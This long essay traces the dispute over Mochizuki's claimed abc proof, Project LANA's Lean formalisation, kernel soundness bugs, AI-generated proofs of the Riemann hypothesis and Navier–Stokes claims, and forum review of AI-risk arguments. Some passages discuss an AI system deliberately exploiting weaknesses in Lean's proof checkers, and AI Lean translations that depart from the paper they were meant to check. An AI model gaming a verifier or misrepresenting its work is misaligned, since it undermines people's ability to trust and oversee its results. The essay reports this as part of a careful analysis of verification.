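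Chow also questioned how unusual the decision was. He said journals publish flawed papers by well-known mathematicians "disturbingly" often, even after experts have privately warned the editors. His example was Wu-Yi Hsiang's claimed proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Hsiang announced it in 1990 and published it in 1993, although Hales had raised serious objections with him several times in between. Woit replied that Hsiang had followed a known approach and left out important details, whereas Scholze was saying Mochizuki's whole approach could not work. Chow agreed that Mochizuki's case had become unprecedented, mainly because two mathematicians who were not referees had published a major criticism before the journal published the papers.

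### Publication and the case for the editors

The papers came out on 5 March 2021. EMS Press's *Special issue on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021) lists 719 pages of mathematics and a one-page preface. Readers commenting on Woit's *ABC is Still a Conjecture* (2021) said that the preface named the committee members but described the referees only as "several mathematicians". The journal released no referees' reports. According to Woit, the editors say that referees considered Scholze's argument but that they cannot make anything public.

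Confidentiality protects referees who give unwelcome verdicts, but it does not require editors to keep the mathematics secret. Woit suggested that the editors publish the substantive part of a report with identifying details removed. If a referee had worked out why the factor of 11 does not cancel, a page or two of explanation could have persuaded specialists who were not convinced by the decision alone.

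Mochizuki's proof therefore went through informal scrutiny as well as refereeing. Anyone could read the objections on Woit's blog and Dupuy and UF's attempts to answer them, but nobody there could stop the journal from publishing the papers or make Mochizuki revise them. The editors had that power, and they decided to publish without giving reasons that a critic could test.

The editors still have arguments in their favor. Mochizuki calls the seven and a half years of refereeing exceptionally thorough. Fesenko says the papers went through ten revisions, and that about 20 mathematicians sent Mochizuki more than 1,000 questions and remarks, all of which he answered. Fesenko also says the editors were "fully aware" of the Scholze–Stix report. According to a reader's summary of an article in the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, the objection was one reason the checking took so long. In another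 Asahi article, which Mochizuki quotes, Tamagawa expressed "100 percent confidence in the refereeing".

No journal had refereed the Scholze–Stix report, and as Dupuy showed, it was not a complete disproof. Fesenko argues that critics should submit proofs of any serious mistake to peer review. A commenter on Woit's 2021 post wrote that editors would never finish if they had to answer every critic who misunderstood a paper. Mochizuki says that in August 2018 he offered to continue the discussions, possibly through representatives of each side. By his account, Scholze and Stix said they were not interested in continuing, and they did not respond to the suggestion of representatives.

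These arguments make it likely that the editors took the papers seriously, but they do not show that anyone answered the objection. Scholze and Stix wrote their report in 2018, so anyone checking it had at most the last two of those seven and a half years. A thousand answered questions help only if some of them concerned the disputed step and the answers were right. Editors could also reply to this objection without having to reply to every critic, since Scholze and Stix had pointed to a specific step and Stix was an expert in anabelian geometry. After publication, Tamagawa told a Japanese newspaper that the counterarguments had been "exhausted" and that the two sides might never meet, according to a machine translation that a reader posted.

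Mochizuki wrote that publication allowed mathematicians to cite his theorems as results proved in a leading international journal. Woit expected this to have little effect because few mathematicians accepted the proof.

### Two reviews that disagree

After publication, two more people gave signed verdicts. The databases zbMATH and Mathematical Reviews publish short reviews to help mathematicians decide what to read. In his review for zbMATH, Scholze summarised the papers and wrote that "the argument given for Corollary 3.12 is not a proof". He added that the published version had not addressed the concerns he had raised in 2017 and 2018.

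The review in Mathematical Reviews, by Mohamed Saïdi, appeared in spring 2022. Mochizuki had long named Saïdi as someone who understood the proof and vouched for it. Saïdi covered the disputed step in a few sentences, writing that Mochizuki "somehow reinterpreted" Theorem 3.11 in Corollary 3.12, and that one can then compare the two volumes. He did not mention any objections. The editors later added a note directing readers to Scholze's "alternative review" for a critique of the corollary.

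Each reviewer had already taken a side. But Scholze named the step he rejected and explained why, so a specialist can check his reasons. Saïdi gave no argument for why the comparison works, which was the point in dispute. One regular contributor to Mathematical Reviews complained that the note made a settled question look like an open debate. Olaf Teschke of zbMATH defended Mathematical Reviews, saying that both services depend on finding willing reviewers and seldom interfere with what an expert writes, so even adding a note was a rare step.

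Hsiang's reviewer in Mathematical Reviews had written that many of the paper's key statements had no acceptable proofs, and that the gaps came where one would expect difficulties. But readers who look up Mochizuki's papers in Mathematical Reviews have to follow the link to zbMATH to find out what the objection is.

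## 2021 to 2026: attempts to settle the dispute after publication

The two sides remained divided after publication. In *Invitation to reopen dialogue concerning IUT*, an email of 30 June, Mochizuki (2022) asked Stix to respond meaningfully within about three months. Mochizuki (2025) writes in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* that Scholze and Stix have refused to respond to numerous such offers. Stix expressed interest in the videos of a conference on IUT in March 2025, so the organisers listed him as an online participant. Mochizuki reports that, according to their data, Stix attended for "0 minutes". Both men refuse to talk to journalists, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*. Most attempts to settle the dispute have therefore come from other people.

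### Joshi's proposed repair

Joshi, whose claim about symmetry groups briefly seemed to help Mochizuki in 2020, now argues that Mochizuki's papers do not prove the disputed inequality, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that the approach cannot work. He claims to have repaired the proof.

Mochizuki thinks his proof needs no repair. He describes Joshi's preprints as a version of IUT that is logically unrelated to the original, and he makes the same complaint about Scholze and Stix. He also says Joshi has published no research in either field the preprints depend on, and he compares the preprints to the "hallucinations" of a chatbot. Scholze agrees with Joshi that the published proof fails, but does not accept that Joshi has supplied the missing argument.

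Mochizuki's criticisms would not show that Joshi is wrong. Joshi's publication record is not evidence for or against any particular step, and a theory unrelated to IUT could still prove abc. But Joshi has not persuaded either side, and experts have not accepted his work. He was still defending it after Mochizuki's 2025 report came out, when Woit updated his blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* with links to a new FAQ and a letter from Joshi.

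Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* mentions a self-taught mathematician who is said to have built on Mochizuki's published theory to shorten one of the subject's most complex proofs to a single page. The shorter proof would be reliable only if the theorems it uses are correct.

### A million dollars for a refereed refutation

In 2023 the Japanese businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a paper showing an essential defect in IUT. The paper must be peer-reviewed, so the Scholze–Stix report does not qualify. Project LANA calls this kind of prize unusual in mathematics.

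The condition again leaves the decision to journals. Its purpose is to screen out the many worthless refutations that a million dollars would otherwise attract. But a gap is hard to turn into a journal article, because a critic can explain in a page or two why a step does not follow, without proving any new theorem. To go further and show that the inequality is false, the critic would need a counterexample, which does not exist if the inequality is true.

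Like Aaronson's $200,000 offer, the prize shows some confidence, because Kawakami loses money if he is wrong. But he has to pay only if somebody writes a refutation and a journal accepts it, which might be unlikely even if the proof fails. Project LANA's history of the dispute, written three years later, mentions no winner, which is weak evidence that the proof is sound.

### Mochizuki turns to formalization

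In September 2025 James Douglas Boyd, who had interviewed Mochizuki at length, published an account of the controversy. He argued that Scholze and Stix had found a contradiction in the way IUT links its copies of arithmetic, and that Mochizuki's algorithms "essentially promise a way around it". In his 30-page October report, Mochizuki called the article "amateur journalism" and denied that the set-up contains any contradiction.

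In the same report, Mochizuki put his hopes in formalization. He had attended a Lean conference in Tokyo by video link that July, and it convinced him that nothing in principle prevents mathematicians from formalizing IUT. He called Lean the "best and perhaps the only technology available" for freeing mathematical truth from social and political pressure.

Mochizuki also saw two difficulties. He knew of no professional mathematician who both understood IUT thoroughly and had expertise in Lean, and he doubted that a verified proof would persuade everyone. He gave the example of a large group of people who believe that Pythagoras's theorem is x² · y² = z² instead of x² + y² = z². They could use Lean to show that "the theorem" is false. Mochizuki thinks Scholze and Stix's followers are making this kind of mistake about IUT. But the example also applies to his own project, because if his formal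 version assumes the disputed step, verifying it in Lean will not show that the published proof is correct.

By April 2026 Mochizuki had some Lean code. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) sets out five stages: the disputed step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, Theorem 3.11 itself, the first two IUT papers, his earlier work, and finally the numerical estimates. He values Lean mainly as a way to communicate the theory, because he considers the theory's logic "rather simple".

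Mochizuki split the disputed step in two by inserting a statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", that is not in the original papers. His code covers only the second half, from 3.11.5 to 3.12. He says that the code records the logic of that half in a form nobody can deny, but that it is still too skeletal to release.

Outsiders cannot test that claim until they see the code and check what it assumes. Skeletal code treats parts of a theory as black boxes, meaning that it assumes them without proof. Mochizuki's group was still writing the code to derive "Theorem 3.11.5" from Theorem 3.11.

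In 2025 Mochizuki expected formalization to take at least several more years, and noted that nobody had finished formalizing Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that AI formalized that proof in 11 days in 2026. But number theorists already understood Wiles's proof, and faster formalization is less useful when those doing it cannot follow the argument.

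### Project LANA

The most detailed examination of the disputed step so far comes from Project LANA ("Lean for ANAbelian geometry"), led by Fumiharu Kato at ZEN University, an online university in Japan. Kato writes in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that he got the idea from a project Scholze started in December 2020, when he challenged Lean users to verify a difficult piece of modern mathematics. A team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz completed the verification in July 2022. When people asked Commelin whether to use Lean on IUT too, he replied that this would make sense only if Japanese experts in the theory took part.

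Kato began preparing the project in autumn 2023 and recruited Commelin and Topaz, who specializes in anabelian geometry. Kedlaya joined in April 2024. He had spoken in favour of the Scholze–Stix objection in 2018 but later concluded that a miscommunication had made IUT look inconsistent. The fifth core member, Yuichiro Hoshi, took part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side and is also working on Mochizuki's own formalization. His role in Project LANA is to explain the theory to the others. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026) also lists about seven students and postdoctoral researchers.

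The team describes itself as neutral, but it has ties to one side. Hoshi is connected with Mochizuki, and some of the team's money comes from Kawakami, who also funds the prize. If these ties have had any influence, they have probably favoured the proof, so the team's failure to reconstruct the argument is more significant.

The members did much of the work at five intensive meetings, which they call bootcamps. At the first, in Kamakura and Zushi in February 2025, they got stuck on a problem they came to call "the wall". They did not understand in what sense one could compare q in the second copy with the powers of q that the link matches it with. In May they went through the theory's main objects in Kelowna, Canada. By their July meeting in Tokyo, the wall had begun to look like a question of whether two routes through a diagram give the same result. In November, at Zaandam in the Netherlands,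 they studied new explanations from Mochizuki.

Topaz and Kato sent Hoshi written questions before the fifth meeting, held in San Diego in February 2026. One was what it means for a certain isomorphism to be "essentially the identity". An isomorphism matches two objects, often in one of many possible ways, whereas the identity leaves everything where it is. By the end of the week, the team had identified precisely where it was stuck but had made no further progress.

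Topaz then wrote the argument in Lean up to the gap. Mochizuki's group built on this code to try to fill the gap, and discussed the work with him online. Project LANA welcomed the exchange but found that the group's code still contained many black boxes, and did not think it had filled the gap. In March 2026 Hoshi acknowledged that many members still felt there was an "insurmountable wall", and said that he had not yet fully carried out his role.

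The team published its interim report on 17 July 2026. One passage refers to Lean code released the same day, but a later passage says the members decided not to publish the code with the report.

### The missing equality

Mochizuki's argument for Corollary 3.12 calculates the size of q in the second copy in two ways. With ℓ = 11 and the notation used for the 2018 objection, the ordinary calculation gives −Q. The second calculation starts with the powers of q in the first copy, applies the procedure of Theorem 3.11, and gives a range of possible sizes, none greater than about 3D − 11Q. If both calculations measure the same quantity, −Q must lie within that range, so −Q ≤ 3D − 11Q, and abc follows.

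Mochizuki calls the two calculations "tautologically equivalent". According to ZEN University's summary of the findings, *Project LANA Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), his papers do not clearly explain why they are equivalent or how to identify one of the many possible outputs with the data that the input determines.

Suppose one surveyor measures a tower, and another concludes from old photographs that the tower in them is at most 50 metres tall. That limit applies to the first surveyor's tower only if the photographs show the same one. Mochizuki says that his procedure keeps its output linked to the original q. Project LANA replies that if "linked" means only that an isomorphism exists, the statement is empty, because all objects of the relevant kind are isomorphic. It would be like saying that both surveyors had looked at a tower, without saying whether it was the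 same one.

The team reduces the problem to a single equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is

ηq = ηS

Each η is a rule that converts an abstract record of size, of the kind the link preserves, into the volume of a region. The rule ηq uses q directly, in the ordinary arithmetic of the second copy. The rule ηS reconstructs the conversion from symmetry groups and also depends on a chosen region S. Project LANA aims to show that the two rules agree for some suitable S.

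Rough arithmetic for ℓ = 11 shows what this would achieve. Under ηq, the record becomes a region of size −Q. Under ηS, it becomes the region S after multiplication by the powers of q, which reduces its size by 11Q on average. The rules therefore agree if

(size of S) − 11Q = −Q

This means that S has size 10Q. If the procedure permits only regions of size up to about 3D, then 10Q is at most about 3D, which is the bound abc needs. The hard part is proving that the procedure permits a region of size 10Q, so one cannot simply choose a region that large and call it suitable.

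Project LANA believes that proving the equality would establish Corollary 3.12 and therefore abc. It has no proof, and says only that the equality is "not manifestly false".

The team gives no verdict on IUT because its members cannot tell whether the papers have a gap or they themselves have missed something. This caution is reasonable, because they compressed an enormous body of mathematics into about 50 pages, treated much of the earlier theory as a black box, and replaced one of Mochizuki's central objects with a simpler one that they consider nearly equivalent. Mochizuki could therefore object, as he did to Scholze and Stix, that they have simplified away something essential. But the team had Hoshi's explanations for more than a year and could ask Mochizuki questions. If the papers contain the argument, they do not present it clearly enough for even readers with this much help to find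 it.

Many members think that the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalize. The team did not reach complete agreement even on that.

### The Scholze–Stix diagram

Project LANA accepts part of the 2018 objection. It redrew Scholze and Stix's diagram and confirmed that the conversions around it are inconsistent with each other. Mochizuki's argument could not prove abc if it had to rely on this diagram.

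But in the team's view, Mochizuki's argument does not rely on the diagram. Scholze and Stix looked for a common scale for comparing a size in the first copy with a size in the second. As Project LANA reads him, Mochizuki compares q with the region that his procedure produces, and both are in the second copy. The link helps to construct that region but does not have to carry sizes from one copy to the other.

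The team also interprets the "blurring" differently from Scholze and Stix, who took it to affect the numbers in the inequality directly, so that it would have to hide the whole factor of 11. Project LANA takes it to affect which regions can serve as S. On this reading, the blurring must allow enough choice of S for the equality to hold, without permitting regions so large that the inequality becomes useless.

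The mismatch in the diagram therefore does not by itself refute Mochizuki's strategy. This weakens Scholze and Stix's case that small changes could not rescue the proof, and it counts against Boyd's claim that the set-up is contradictory. It helps the published proof much less, because Mochizuki still has to show that the two calculations agree. Project LANA and Scholze and Stix find the problem in the same step and connect it with how one identifies different copies of the real number line. Project LANA takes no position on whether anyone can repair the argument or how hard that would be.

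### Why the dispute lasts

Philosophers call a disagreement "deep" when argument cannot resolve it, often because the two sides also disagree about what would settle it. Mathematicians seldom have this problem because they largely agree on what a proof has to do, but in this dispute they disagree about which side has to provide one.

Mochizuki still puts the burden of proof on his critics. He says he has asked people who trust Scholze and Stix where to find a precise statement and complete proof that their simplified theory is logically related to his, and has never received a meaningful answer. But one can ask his supporters the same question about the equivalence of his two calculations.

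The dispute has also discouraged the work that might end it. Mochizuki's April 2026 report describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians will not study the papers until they have some confidence in the theory, and cannot gain that confidence without studying them. In a similar account published by the ZEN Mathematics Center, Kedlaya says that efforts to understand IUT stalled because progress was slow and many people believed that Scholze and Stix had found a fundamental inconsistency. Their objection gave busy experts a good reason to stop reading, so few people outside Mochizuki's circle knew the theory well enough to notice any weakness in the objection.

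Project LANA's equation may make the disagreement easier to resolve, because both sides now have a definite statement to prove or disprove. If the team is right about what follows from the equation, proving it would rescue the argument. If someone showed that no suitable S exists, this route to abc would fail, although the conjecture could still be true.

As of October 2026, the abc conjecture has no generally accepted proof. Spektrum reports that most experts regard it as open, while Mochizuki maintains that he proved it in 2012. Project LANA plans to continue its discussions with him and to restate the remaining questions so that it can translate them into Lean. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician at Kyoto University, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028, partly so that people can discuss related ideas without taking a side on IUT. Mochizuki expects a workshop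 on the theory in spring 2028, with formalization as one of its main topics.

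## Computer-checked proofs as a third way to test a claim

Neither bloggers nor referees settled whether Mochizuki had proved abc, and Project LANA could not complete its Lean version of the proof because the argument was missing a step. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their staff began to release complete Lean proofs of famous conjectures. Anyone with a large enough computer can check such a proof without understanding it, but people still have to decide whether the computer has checked a proof of the right statement.

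Hales turned to computer verification because referees could not finish checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture that he and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998. Xataka recounts that after four years, a panel of twelve referees for *Annals of Mathematics* said it was 99% certain that the proof was correct. In January 2003, Hales announced a project to verify the proof by computer, and he finished it in August 2014.

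### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a large program called the elaborator turns what the user writes into a fully explicit proof, and a much smaller one called the kernel checks that proof against a short list of rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

Lean treats a proof as an object that a program can build. A proof of "A and B", for example, is a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", one writes a function that takes such a pair and returns it in reverse order. The kernel confirms that the function always returns the right kind of object. A long proof contains many steps like this one, all checked by the same rules.

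The kernel's check therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. If an AI model invents a lemma or the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's rules and the axioms the proof uses. Lean has three standard axioms. An author can add more, or write "sorry" to leave a step unproved, but Lean can list every such assumption behind a theorem.

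The kernel's check does not show that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. In January 2026, Lean users discussed someone's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of them, Tomas Skrivan, looked up the formal statement the claim relied on and thought it was wrong, because each solution came with a real number T, apparently the time up to which it had to last (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). Mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time. The open question is whether they can always continue forever, so even a flawless proof of the weaker statement would have added very little.

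### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel can also have bugs, and in July 2026 one of them allowed a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture to pass. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the opposite and contained no "sorry". According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code on 28 July to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

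The bug concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members, and it is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, like a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the kernel failed to check certain parameters of such types properly. A malicious program could exploit this to make the kernel accept "False", or any other statement, as a theorem. The bug was unrelated to the Collatz conjecture itself.

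Users can guard against such bugs by running a second kernel written by someone else. The Hindustan Times explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did not have the bug that Kumar had exploited. But his proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed, so both kernels accepted it. Independent checkers protect well against accidents, but less well against a person or an AI system that deliberately looks for a weakness in each of them.

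Six days before the Collatz fix, the release notes of Lean (2026) had reported another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect users who followed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), about a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked. The error that let it through was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants have had similar problems.

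Kumar's result was easy to doubt because mathematicians generally expect the Collatz conjecture to be true. They would be less suspicious of a false proof of something they already believed.

### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann hypothesis

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, published four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as verified in Lean. In substance, they are:

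1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?

Eight days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This would limit how irregularly the primes are distributed. If each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, one would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error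 in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his attempts to get a readable version from Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages, which he did not release. At ten pages an hour, a specialist would need about twelve working years to read them. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

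The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying that the proof is correct and satisfies all four of Buzzard's criteria. No journal had yet assessed the proof.

The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and was in place before Alpöge had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The one-line statement is that every complex zero s of the zeta function has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1). Lean counts n from 0, so the numbers of that form are −2, −4, −6 and so on.

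A small slip in that line could have changed the meaning of the statement. With −2(n + 2), the exceptions would start at −4, and the zero at −2 would make the statement false. With an added condition that the real part of s is greater than 1, the statement would be true but worthless, because the zeta function has no zeros there. Alpöge did not write the definition, so he could not have chosen a convenient version.

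Programs did most of the remaining checking. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Dozens of other people also compiled the code. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

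For the fourth question, they ran several independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Nanoda took just under 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. Con-leche comes with its own formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This addresses the Collatz problem more directly than adding another ordinary checker would, although it still depends on the computer running con-leche correctly.

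When Sutherland last updated his page on 20 November, Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported copy, and older versions of two other checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one of the types it uses. The next day's statement listed the kernel among the programs that had checked the proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof, but he published the files so that others could repeat the checks without it.

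Commercial interests could have made people suspicious. According to Mint (2026), Anthropic was about to list its shares, so Alpöge asked its chief executive whether he could announce the result. But the timing could not affect the outcome of a check that outsiders could run on their own computers.

The evidence that the theorem is true is therefore very strong. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses in Lean, but he saw no sign of that here and expected the proof to stand. He noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been retracted. That record covers only a short period. The code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family, but not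 for every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis.

### Navier–Stokes: a paper and code that differ

OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem on 8 September, this time with a paper. It said its model had shown that a smooth three-dimensional flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. The paper is 166 pages long, and the Lean code has hundreds of thousands of lines. Lean's creator told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had run the code through checkers they built themselves, and that it passed.

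The code establishes the theorem, but it does not establish that the paper's argument for it is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain the difference with an expression from school algebra:

x³ − x² − x + 1

The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a false proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked for a Lean version of that proof, the model returned a correct proof using the right factors. Lean accepted it, even though the proof they had supplied was false.

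In such a translation, the AI keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. The code does not have to follow the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding another one.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's paper and code differ. In the first, the paper bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the code uses m + 5. The paper treats each function as a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers of size k. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave by about kᵐ, and another step in the argument can multiply it by k again. The bound on m + 4 derivatives of the other function contributes a factor of about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. This leaves about 1/k³, which is small enough for the sum over all pairs to converge. The extra derivative in the code makes this 1/k⁴.

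Both sums converge, so this mismatch looks harmless. But a reader has to work through the paper's reasoning to see that, because the code does not check the stronger estimate.

The second mismatch is larger. The paper compares two possible flows and bounds a term involving pressure using only the size of the difference between them. The code's bound also depends on how sharply that difference changes from place to place, and the code proves it by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that one cannot derive the paper's bound from the code's by the paper's method.

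They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Two proofs would be stronger evidence that the theorem is true, but the paper would still need a referee.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. This means no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. Careful readers can still compare one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did by hand with some help from GPT-6 Astra.

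Mathematicians are also debating whether OpenAI's theorem answers the original Navier–Stokes question. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since claimed to have proved an important variation in which no external force pushes the fluid.

### Yang–Mills: a proof held by a committee

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the forces between elementary particles, and its predictions match experiments, but nobody had given it a rigorous mathematical foundation. OpenAI claimed to have solved only the first part of the Clay problem, which asks for such a foundation and also for a proof of a "mass gap", meaning roughly that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

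OpenAI published its model's output for two other results that day, but gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. In effect, the committee refereed a result that the company had already announced. Outsiders had the disadvantages of confidential refereeing without its usual benefit, because they heard the claim while the argument was still secret.

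About a month later, after public criticism, the committee released the manuscript and its own assessments. For the central claim about pure Yang–Mills theory, the assessments mainly compare the text with the Lean code, the comparison that was missing for Navier–Stokes. The assessments of further material, including a theory that OpenAI linked to the Standard Model of particle physics, are incomplete. Some critics deny that the manuscript settles even the existence half of the Clay problem. Rerunning the code cannot resolve that disagreement, which is about whether the formal statement describes the theory in the problem.

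### What remains for blogs and journals

Formal checking could ease the shortage of readers that leaves most claimed proofs unexamined. According to Lean's creator, Tao now tells people who write to him with a proof of a conjecture to check it in Lean first, which used to be an unreasonable demand. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from a rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a research page takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166 pages would have taken people 132,800 hours. OpenAI formalized them in 17 hours. An unknown author with access to a capable model could now get a proof through the Lean check without persuading any expert to read it.

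Experts would still have to check what the theorem says. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, hopes that Lean can help people oversee complex arguments produced by AI by checking the answers, which would leave people to check the questions. For an argument about AI risk, that would include checking the definitions of words such as "goal", and it is far from clear that anyone could define them precisely enough for Lean.

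Experts also have to explain why a theorem holds. In March, Fortnow asked on Computational Complexity (2026) whether a verified proof of P ≠ NP would be satisfying if you couldn't understand it. The Riemann proof has made this a practical question, because mathematicians may soon use the theorem with confidence although few of them, if any, can say why it is true. The theorem would then have only part of what expert acceptance normally involves. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, while Aaronson thinks understanding it will probably take years. Blogs suit this work because readers can ask questions and improve one another's explanations, as they did with Deolalikar's paper.

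Formal recognition takes even longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute could not award the prize before late 2028 because of the two-year wait after publication, and someone would first have to write a version that a journal is willing to publish. As with Perelman's preprints, other mathematicians may end up writing the account that people read.

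Lean also cannot determine who deserves the credit. A commenter on Aaronson's post linked to an announcement about Alessandro Masullo and suggested that he might have proved the result months earlier, in a proof about 2% as long. Specialists will have to read his argument to find out whether he did.

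## How conceptual AI risk arguments are scrutinised

A proof assistant cannot check whether developers will build dangerous AI systems, so people have to assess arguments about AI risk by reading them. For years most public criticism of these arguments came from forum users. Funders, philosophers and the editors of a new journal have since tried more organised methods.

### Comments and votes

Much of the debate takes place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that dates from 2009. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum, but its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can join and comment. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from established users count for more.

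No editor picks the readers or tells them what to judge. Readers may upvote an argument because they think it is sound, or only because they find it interesting or already agreed with it. Authors often reply to critics but do not have to.

*Review AI Alignment posts* appealed for more reviewing. One participant in the comments thought that forum users discuss a lot whether research is worth doing, but very little whether its details are right. Mathematics journals also separate these two questions. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, also thought that commenters were poor at engaging with details, and that many did not know enough machine learning to judge technical papers.

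Some of the closest reading happens in private. Shah said he usually sends feedback on papers to their authors. He said publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. Another participant mentioned posts that had been reviewed in detail in a private document before they appeared. These private reviews make a lack of public comments even harder to interpret.

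### LessWrong's annual review

Each December, LessWrong users judge which older posts have lasted, in a process that LessWrong describes as having three stages. Users first spend two weeks casting preliminary votes, and any post with two votes goes forward. They then have a month to write reviews. Posts with at least one written review enter a final vote, in which each user has a limited number of points and each extra vote on the same post uses more of them than the last. In the standard version of this system, one vote uses one point, two use four in total and three use nine.

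AI risk is a major subject of the review. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) reports that users nominated 339 posts from 2022, up from 291 the year before, and that a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI led the early voting.

Voters judge posts by their value rather than their correctness, so a flawed argument can deserve a high place because it started a useful discussion. Authors can ignore the public reviews and ranking. Some users also doubt that the process is fair. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* expected the most active users to gain influence because only they would use their whole voting budget, and asked why a post without any reviews had reached the final vote.

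The organiser who wrote *Review AI Alignment posts* wanted to use the review of 2021 posts, with 88 alignment posts under consideration, as a trial for the whole field. He had hesitated to set up anything more official because researchers did not yet share standards of quality. Shah doubted that the trial would work, since reviewers would have to reason better than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers only had to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah conceded the point but still expected reviewers to miss errors.

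### Full reviews of forum posts

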